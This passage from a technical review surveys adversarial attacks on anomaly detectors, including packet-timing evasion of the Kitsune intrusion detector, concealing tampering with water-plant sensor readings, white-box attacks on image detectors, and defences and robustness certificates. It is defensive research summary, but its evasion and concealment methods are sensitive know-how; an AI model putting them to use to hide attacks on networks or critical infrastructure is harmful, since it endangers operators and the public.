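To search the possibilities, Han and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which improves a group of candidate solutions together. Each candidate $x$ is a list of packet times, the number of extra packets before each original one, and the timing, protocol layers and size of those extras. The program rebuilds the packets from this list, computes their features and measures how far they are from the generated ones. Each candidate then moves by an amount $v$, which the program updates by the rule

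$$v \leftarrow \omega v + r_1 c_1 (b - x) + r_2 c_2 (g - x)$$

where $b$ is the best version of that candidate so far and $g$ is the best found by any candidate. The constants $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weight of each term, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random. The program rounds quantities such as the number of packets to whole numbers. Because every candidate is a set of packets, the attack cannot end with features that no traffic could produce. Ten candidates and five rounds gave what Han and colleagues considered the best balance between evasion and computing time.

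They replayed the altered traffic on a test network to check that it still worked. The evasion rate in the table is the percentage by which the attack reduced the number of malicious packets that Kitsune flagged. The third column is for an attacker who did not know Kitsune's features and used other common ones instead.

| Traffic | Evasion, features known | Evasion, features unknown | Effect on the attack |
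|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 99.4% | 83.5% | took 3.0 times as long |
| Fuzzing | 98.7% | 82.7% | took 24% less time |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% | took 4.1 times as long |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | 53.2% | lost 39% of its bandwidth |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% | took 4.0 times as long |
| Distributed flood | 55.9% | 33.1% | lost 36% of its bandwidth |

Evasion exceeded 97% for three of the six types of traffic. The altered Mirai scan still found all eight open devices, and the port scan found the same three open ports. Much of a flood's harm comes from its bandwidth, so the evasion rate somewhat overstates the attacker's success with floods.

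The distributed flood was the least successful at evading detection because its anomaly scores began many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other traffic. The attack cut them by more than 99.99% on average, yet Kitsune still flagged almost half as many packets as before. The attacker had used up the permitted delay and extra packets. The restrictions do appear to have helped the detector here, but mainly because the flood was so far from normal.

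The attack's evasion rate averaged about 84% across the six types. In the NetMasquerade comparison, where it is called Traffic Manipulator, its rate against Kitsune was similar, at 80.2%. Other researchers ran that test with different traffic, so the original result does not seem to depend on one favourable experiment.

Han and colleagues also ran the attack against KitNET, an isolation forest and four supervised models. This is a fairer comparison, because the same limits on packets apply to every target. The table gives evasion rates in per cent, using either Kitsune's packet features or features of whole flows:

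| Model | Mirai, packet features | Distributed flood, packet features | Mirai, flow features | Distributed flood, flow features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitNET | 99.4 | 55.9 | 38.9 | 32.0 |
| Isolation forest | 33.6 | 17.7 | 37.3 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 45.2 | 50.6 | 38.8 | 50.4 |
| Logistic regression | 54.7 | 70.6 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Decision tree | 60.4 | 69.9 | 30.8 | 35.6 |
| Support vector machine | 40.3 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 40.9 |

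The isolation forest was harder to evade than the average supervised model in all four tests, and KitNET was harder in three. Most of these differences are modest. Compared with the multilayer perceptron, KitNET was much easier to evade on the Mirai packet features, about as hard on two of the other tests, and clearly harder on one. None of these gaps is close to the gap of more than 80 points under JSMA. Much of the change is probably because this attack aims for normal-looking features, which an attack written for classifiers does not.

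Han and colleagues suggest that KitNET's grouping of features also makes it vulnerable. The 10% of features that the attack exploited most belonged to more than half of the groups. Disguising one group while leaving a related one unchanged can raise KitNET's score, as in the earlier two-group example, but changing packet timing affects many groups at once.

### Concealing an attack on a water system

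In an industrial plant, sensors report to small computers called programmable logic controllers, which pass the readings to a central monitoring system. An attacker who tampers with a pump can also falsify the readings that would reveal it. Falsifying them doesn't interfere with the tampering, whereas a network intruder's packets have to both carry out the attack and look normal. Each reading is a number that the attacker can replace, much like a pixel. The limit is how many sensors the attacker controls.

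*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested this on two water distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulation with 43 sensors. WADI is a physical test plant, and the study used 82 of its sensors. The detector was an autoencoder trained on normal readings, with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

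One study compared three ways of hiding an attack. A replay attack sends normal readings recorded earlier. In an iterative attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps any that lower the error, and repeats. A learning-based attack needs no access to the detector. The attacker trains a separate autoencoder on normal readings, feeds it the abnormal ones, and sends its output to the monitoring system.

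The table gives detection rates, in per cent, when the attacker could falsify every reading and when the attacker could falsify only those from a single controller:

| System and sensors controlled | No concealment | Replay | Iterative | Learning-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all | 60 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| WADI, all | 68 | 7 | 7 | 31 |
| BATADAL, one controller | 60 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| WADI, one controller | 68 | 64 | 12 | 36 |

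Replaying only some of the readings can make an attack easier to detect. If a replayed tank level shows steady water while a genuine flow meter shows the tank draining, each reading may be normal alone, but the combination is abnormal. In tests on BATADAL with sensors chosen to suit the attacker, replay raised the detection rate unless it covered at least 40 of the 43 sensors. However, replaying the readings from one BATADAL controller lowered the detection rate from 60% to 36%, so Erba and colleagues' results do not support their general conclusion that replay increases detection when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors.

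The iterative attack needed far fewer sensors. With four of WADI's 82 sensors, it cut the detection rate from 68% to 12%, and with 15 it did as well as with all 82. An autoencoder checks whether readings agree with one another, but a few well-chosen false values can evidently restore enough agreement to bring the average error below the threshold.

The learning-based attack also worked on two other kinds of neural-network detector that predict sensor readings. In a live test at the WADI plant, where the attacker controlled all the sensors, the autoencoder caught four of five manipulations when they were not concealed and none when Erba and colleagues simulated either the iterative or the learning-based attack. Erba and colleagues did not test a supervised classifier, so their results don't show whether one would have done better.

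An attacker who tries to conceal tampering can still leave traces if their model of the plant is inaccurate. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) tested an attack that adjusts sensor readings to cancel the visible effects of tampering, using a model that did not match the plant exactly. PASAD, which looks for changes in the structure of a sensor's signal over time, flagged the attack soon after it began. CUSUM, which adds up deviations until they cross a threshold, took much longer and crossed its threshold by a much smaller margin. Both thresholds were just above the highest value in attack-free runs. A somewhat noisier plant would need a higher threshold, so CUSUM might have missed the attack there.

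## Attacks that know the detector

Hashemi and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of three network detectors, but the attacker was still limited by what traffic can look like. Images have almost no such limits, so white-box attacks on image detectors test whether anomaly detectors resist an attacker who has full knowledge and can change the input almost freely.

### White-box attacks on image detectors

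In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) ran eight attacks on seven autoencoder-based anomaly detectors. They used five datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 photographs, MVTec-AD (photographs of products and materials, some with defects) and ShanghaiTech (surveillance video). For the first three, they treated one class at a time as normal and the others as anomalies, then averaged the results.

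The paper's main attack is PGD aimed at the anomaly score. It lowers the scores of anomalous images and raises those of normal ones. The table gives the AUROC of a plain autoencoder, and the last two columns show two defences. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, as a fraction of the full range of values.

| Dataset | Limit | No attack | PGD | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, PrincipaLS |
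|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 |
| ShanghaiTech | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.223 |

On MNIST, one detector scored the anomaly higher than the normal image in 96% of random pairs before the attack and 5% after it. The AUROC of the other six detectors, which measures the same fraction, fell from between 0.946 and 0.979 to between 0.056 and 0.295. Another attack cut the plain autoencoder's AUROC to 0.014 by changing only a border one pixel wide, about 12% of the image, although it could change those pixels by up to 160/255. The results for CIFAR-10 and ShanghaiTech are less informative, because the autoencoder did little better than guessing before any attack.

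Lo and colleagues also measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They used MI-FGSM, a repeated form of FGSM that carries some of each step's direction into the next. On MNIST, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.022 when the attacker knew the autoencoder (a white-box attack) and 0.790 when the attacker built the attack on a different anomaly detector and transferred it. On MVTec-AD, the figures were 0.022 and 0.595. A detector can therefore look fairly robust under a transfer attack even though a white-box attack reduces its AUROC to nearly zero.

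The attack altered normal images as well as anomalies, so an AUROC of 0.051 does not mean that 95% of anomalies evaded the detector. Suppose every normal image scores 1, every anomaly scores 3, and the attack can shift any score by 1.2. If it raises the normal scores to 2.2 and lowers the anomaly scores to 1.8, the AUROC is 0. If it lowers only the anomaly scores, they still exceed the normal scores and the AUROC stays at 1. In both cases, whether the anomalies evade detection depends on the threshold, because their score of 1.8 is below a threshold of 2 but above a threshold of 1.5.

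ARAE, the adversarially trained autoencoder by Salehi and colleagues, may have done well in its original test and badly in the test by Lo and colleagues because only the second test attacked both normal and anomalous images. Salehi and colleagues altered only normal images, with a limit of 0.1, and ARAE kept an AUROC of 0.76 with 8s as the normal class. Lo and colleagues altered both groups with nearly the same limit, 25/255, and ARAE's AUROC fell to 0.133. The tests also differed in that Lo and colleagues rebuilt ARAE with their own network and averaged over all ten digits.

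### Why defences made for classifiers helped little

Adversarial training is a standard defence for classifiers. At each step, the defender attacks the current model and then trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Lo and colleagues tested this method on the plain autoencoder, along with four other defences designed for classifiers. Under PGD, the defended autoencoder's AUROC was between 0.295 and 0.504 on MNIST, no better than guessing, and never exceeded 0.092 on MVTec-AD.

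Adversarial training can prepare a classifier for altered examples of every class, but an anomaly detector has no anomalies to alter during training. The attacks used in training therefore only raise the anomaly scores of normal images, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal images altered to look abnormal. It never sees an anomaly altered to look normal, which is what an evasion attack produces.

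A classifier has to preserve enough information to tell many classes apart, while an anomaly detector only has to reconstruct normal data. PrincipaLS, the defence that Lo and colleagues propose, takes advantage of this by discarding most of the information in the encoder's output.

For a 32-by-32 image, the encoder produces a 4-by-4 grid with a list of numbers at each position. PrincipaLS first replaces each list with a single number, which measures how far the list extends along one learned direction. It then describes the resulting 16 numbers as a combination of eight learned patterns. Finally, it reverses both steps to produce a full-sized grid for the decoder. Each reduction followed by its reversal has the form

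$$z \mapsto \mu + UU^\top (z - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is a learned average and the columns of $U$ are the learned directions. These come from normal images and stay fixed after training, so the attacker can influence only eight numbers. If the detector has learned from 8s, the decoder tends to turn any input into an 8. An altered 1 then comes out looking like an 8, and its reconstruction error stays high.

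With adversarial training added, PrincipaLS had a higher AUROC under PGD than every other defence on all five datasets, though its AUROC exceeded 0.5 only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Lo and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks, one to make the encoder's output pass through PrincipaLS unchanged and the other to push the reduced output away from that of the original image. Neither did better than ordinary PGD, which is some evidence for the defence but doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

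### Training on artificial anomalies

More recent detectors find defects in unaltered images much more reliably but have proved just as vulnerable to attack. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) attacked ten existing detectors and its own, altering both normal and anomalous images with 1,000 steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255. The table shows the AUROC before and after the attack for some of these detectors, on MVTec-AD and on VisA, another collection of product photographs.

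| Detector | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 → 0.039 | 0.951 → 0.017 |
| ReContrast | 0.995 → 0.000 | 0.975 → 0.067 |
| GeneralAD | 0.992 → 0.137 | 0.959 → 0.145 |
| GLASS | 0.999 → 0.067 | 0.988 → 0.072 |
| PrincipaLS | 0.638 → 0.106 | 0.589 → 0.093 |
| RODEO | 0.615 → 0.049 | 0.631 → 0.038 |
| PatchGuard | 0.881 → 0.711 | 0.885 → 0.743 |

PrincipaLS did worse here than the 0.243 that Lo and colleagues reported on MVTec-AD, but the limit was four times as large.

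PatchGuard trains on artificial anomalies, which give the detector a second class to separate from normal data. To make one, it uses a pretrained network to locate the main object in a normal image, then distorts a randomly placed rectangle there, between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height. Because PatchGuard knows which pixels it changed, it can train the detector to locate defects as well as detect them. The detector is a transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and processes each patch using information from others. It trains on normal images, artificial anomalies and attacked versions of both. The training also pushes the detector to use more of the other patches when processing each one. Nafez and colleagues found that this is associated with smaller losses under attack.

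Training on artificial anomalies was not enough. GLASS also does this, but its AUROC on MVTec-AD fell to 0.067 under attack. Nafez and colleagues report that GLASS and similar detectors still did poorly after adversarial training. RODEO, which was designed to combine artificial anomalies with adversarial training, did poorly on these detailed images even without an attack. How the anomalies are made therefore seems to matter a great deal. PatchGuard's robustness also came with weaker detection on unaltered MVTec-AD images, where its AUROC was 0.881, while several ordinary detectors exceeded 0.99.

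Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, study how a detector should learn from the second class, anomalies. Their method, COBRA, creates anomalies by applying at least two severe distortions, such as rotation or extreme blurring, to a normal image. It then estimates how likely the result would be among normal images, and tries again if it still looks normal. They prefer this to collecting outside images as anomalies, which is expensive and can bias the detector towards the anomalies in the collection.

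COBRA builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two lightly altered views of the same image and dissimilar outputs for different images. Applied to normal images and artificial anomalies together, this also pushes normal images away from one another. In a batch of 64 normal images and 64 anomalies, each image has 127 others to move away from, and 63 of them belong to its own group. Mirzaei and colleagues call these "spurious negative pairs" and argue that they reduce the separation between the groups. COBRA's loss for one view $x_1$ of an image is

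$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_1,x_2)/\tau} - e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_1,\bar x)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_1,x_k)/\tau}}$$

where $x_2$ is the other view of the same image, $\bar x$ is its counterpart in the opposite group, and sim measures the similarity of the network's outputs. The sum runs over $x_2$ and the views of all other images, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The second term in the numerator is COBRA's addition. It gives extra weight to separating a normal image from its distorted version, which certainly belongs to the other group. Mirzaei and colleagues report a 26.1% improvement in AUROC under attack over earlier methods.

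### Adding attacked examples without labels

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) adds attacked examples to a detector's training data without labeling them, so the detector gets no explicit second class. The detectors screen the inputs to neural networks that predict blood glucose, death in intensive care, or sepsis. The attacker raises a patient's sensor readings, such as heart rate, to cause a wrong prediction.

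ROAST simulates an attack on each patient's data, splits the patients into two groups by how much the attack affects them, and trains the detector only on the less affected group. This leaves out 72% to 93% of patients, which could make the normal region too narrow and cause false alarms. ROAST therefore adds attacked versions of the selected patients' readings to the training data, which widens the region somewhat.

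Compared with training on unaltered data from all patients, ROAST raised the detection rate by an average of 16.2% under URET, an attack that does not use gradients, and 3.93% under FGSM. These relative increases varied widely. Under URET, the detection rate of a one-class support vector machine rose by 89.8% on the intensive-care data. Under FGSM, MAD-GAN, a detector based on a generative adversarial network, did not improve. Training time fell by an average of 88.3%, not counting the initial simulation and grouping.

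ROAST also made some results worse. Under FGSM, the precision of a nearest-neighbour detector, the share of its alarms that were real attacks, fell from 0.60 to 0.39. Under PGD, the stronger attack, detectors trained with ROAST on selected patients caught 62% of attacks on average, compared with 65% for detectors trained on all patients with attacked examples added.

The thresholds make these results hard to apply to a working system. Four of the five detectors used a threshold near the median training score. A detector trained only on normal readings would therefore flag about half of them, far too many for most hospitals.

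Elnawawy and colleagues describe FGSM and PGD as white-box attacks, but their attacker knows only the prediction network. None of the attacks is designed to lower the anomaly score. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector might evade it more often.

### Adaptive attacks on detectors of altered images

Carlini and Wagner showed how much this knowledge can matter in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They examined ten methods for detecting altered images and defeated all of them by writing loss functions suited to each defence. A simple loss of this kind is

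$$\lVert\delta\rVert + a\,\ell(x+\delta) + b\,\max\big(0,\; s(x+\delta)-t\big)$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and $a$ and $b$ set the weights. The last term penalises the attacker only while the detector would flag the image. With $b = 0$, the attack ignores the detector, as the attacks on ROAST did.

Many of the ten methods failed even when the attacker did not know about them. They relied on properties that their designers believed all altered images share, but Carlini and Wagner found that altered images need not have them. Knowledge of the detector also made a large difference in the sensor study by Chebolu and colleagues.

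It is less clear how often real attackers have this knowledge. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, agree that an attack designed for a known defence often defeats it, but argue that an attacker is less likely to have full knowledge of a detector than of the classifier it protects. They also note that a detector trained on examples of known attacks can do poorly against unfamiliar attacks, which is a risk of giving a detector a second class to learn.

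### Is detecting altered inputs easier than classifying them?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to reject altered images than to label them correctly. A system that either labels an input or rejects it is called robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels unaltered inputs correctly and no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less makes it accept a wrong label. It may reject altered inputs.

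Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an input $\hat x$, the new classifier searches all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the original system accepts, and uses that point's label. If an attacker produced $\hat x$ by moving an unaltered input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the search will find an accepted point, because $x$ itself is close enough. Any other accepted point in the search area is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so it must also have the correct label. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

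For example, suppose one class of inputs is at 0 and another at 10. A system that accepts only values within 1 of either point is robust at a distance of 8. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted values only between 0 and 1, and correctly assigns the first class.

For images with thousands of pixels, the search would take impractically long, but the proof can still be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built, so those claims were probably too optimistic. Under the proof, detection could still be easier than classification, since the detector may withstand changes twice as large and may need much less computing time.

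The theorem covers detectors attached to classifiers that label the accepted inputs. A similar argument applies to a stand-alone anomaly detector, which assigns no such labels. Suppose it accepts all unaltered normal inputs and flags every harmful input even after any change of up to $\varepsilon$. A new model could classify an input as normal whenever the detector accepts some point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. That model would classify both normal and harmful inputs correctly after any change of up to $\varepsilon/2$.

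However, this result does not necessarily cast doubt on an anomaly detector. The claims about the 12 detectors were implausible because researchers know how hard it is to classify many kinds of altered images. A large margin is plausible if harmful inputs lie far from normal ones, as in the earlier example with normal values up to 3 and attacks at 10.

The argument also does not apply to a detector meant to catch only particular attacks, such as transfer attacks. It does not directly apply when an attacker can add packets but not remove them, because the proof assumes that an attacker who can change one input into another can also change it back.

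### A margin that holds against every attack

One kind of detector can guarantee that evasion requires at least a certain change, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee requires a score that changes by no more than the distance the input moves, a property called 1-Lipschitz:

$$|s(x+\delta) - s(x)| \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

To evade the detector, the attacker has to lower the score from $s(x)$ to $t$, so the smallest change that works satisfies

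$$c_t(x) \ge s(x) - t$$

An input with a score of 5 and a threshold of 2 has to move a distance of at least 3. The earlier linear autoencoder meets this condition if its score is the reconstruction error without squaring, which is why the smallest distance needed to evade it was exactly $\sqrt{s(x)} - \sqrt{t}$. But the autoencoder gave the distant point (50, 50) a score of zero, so the guarantee is useful only if harmful inputs score well above the threshold.

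*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) trains a network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction. The network learns to separate normal data from artificial points, which start out spread evenly over the input space and move closer to the boundary during training. Ideally, an anomaly's score becomes its distance from the normal data.

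An ordinary network trained on similar artificial points gives a much weaker guarantee. Béthune and colleagues measured the steepest slope in its output on five datasets with two features each and found values from 27 to 1,421. With a slope of 1,421, a gap of 3 between score and threshold gives a guaranteed distance of at most about 0.002.

The 1-Lipschitz property also gives a minimum AUROC under attack without running one. If an attacker can move both normal and anomalous inputs by up to $\varepsilon$, their scores can approach each other by at most $2\varepsilon$. The certified AUROC is therefore

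$$\Pr\big(s(x_{\text{anomaly}}) - s(x_{\text{normal}}) > 2\varepsilon\big)$$

Averaged over the ten possible normal classes, the certified values were:

| Largest total change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 8/255 | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 16/255 | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 36/255 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 72/255 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

An evasion attack changes only the harmful inputs, so the same values hold for changes twice as large. The MNIST detector's average AUROC would stay at or above 0.784 for changes of up to 72/255. The certified AUROC varies widely between digits. When both normal and harmful inputs can change by up to 72/255, it is 0.962 with 1s as the normal class but only 0.141 with 2s.

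Béthune and colleagues also attacked their 1-Lipschitz detector and Deep SVDD with PGD, limiting the total change in the same way for both. Their detector was much more robust, especially on CIFAR-10. Before the attack, the two were about equally accurate on MNIST, but Deep SVDD was better on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.648 compared with 0.574. On larger photographs, with cats as the normal class and dogs as anomalies, their detector's AUROC barely exceeded 0.55. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same kind of animal, so a guarantee based on it may protect a detector that is not very useful.

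A supervised classifier with a 1-Lipschitz output has the same kind of margin around its boundary, so the guarantee does not come from learning only normal data.

### Whether the attacks were the same size

None of these white-box studies of image anomaly detectors included an attack on an ordinary supervised classifier under the same limit. They show that knowing the detector makes evasion much easier, but not whether a classifier would have been even easier to evade. Nafez and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 for all eleven detectors. Lo and colleagues used the same limit for every detector on a given dataset, but the limit ranged from 2/255 on MVTec-AD to 25/255 on MNIST, so comparing their results across datasets does not show which detector can withstand a larger change.

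The certificates use yet another measure. A limit of 25/255 per pixel on a 32-by-32 image allows a total change of up to

$$\frac{25}{255} \times \sqrt{1024} \approx 3.14$$

measured as ordinary distance. The largest change in the certificate table is 72/255, or 0.28, so the attack on MNIST by Lo and colleagues could move an image about 11 times as far. Good performance at the smaller distance does not contradict near-total failure at the larger one.

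The packet attack by Han and colleagues and the photograph study by Barni and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. But the attacker in the packet study did not know the models, and Barni and colleagues did not attack the one-class model directly.
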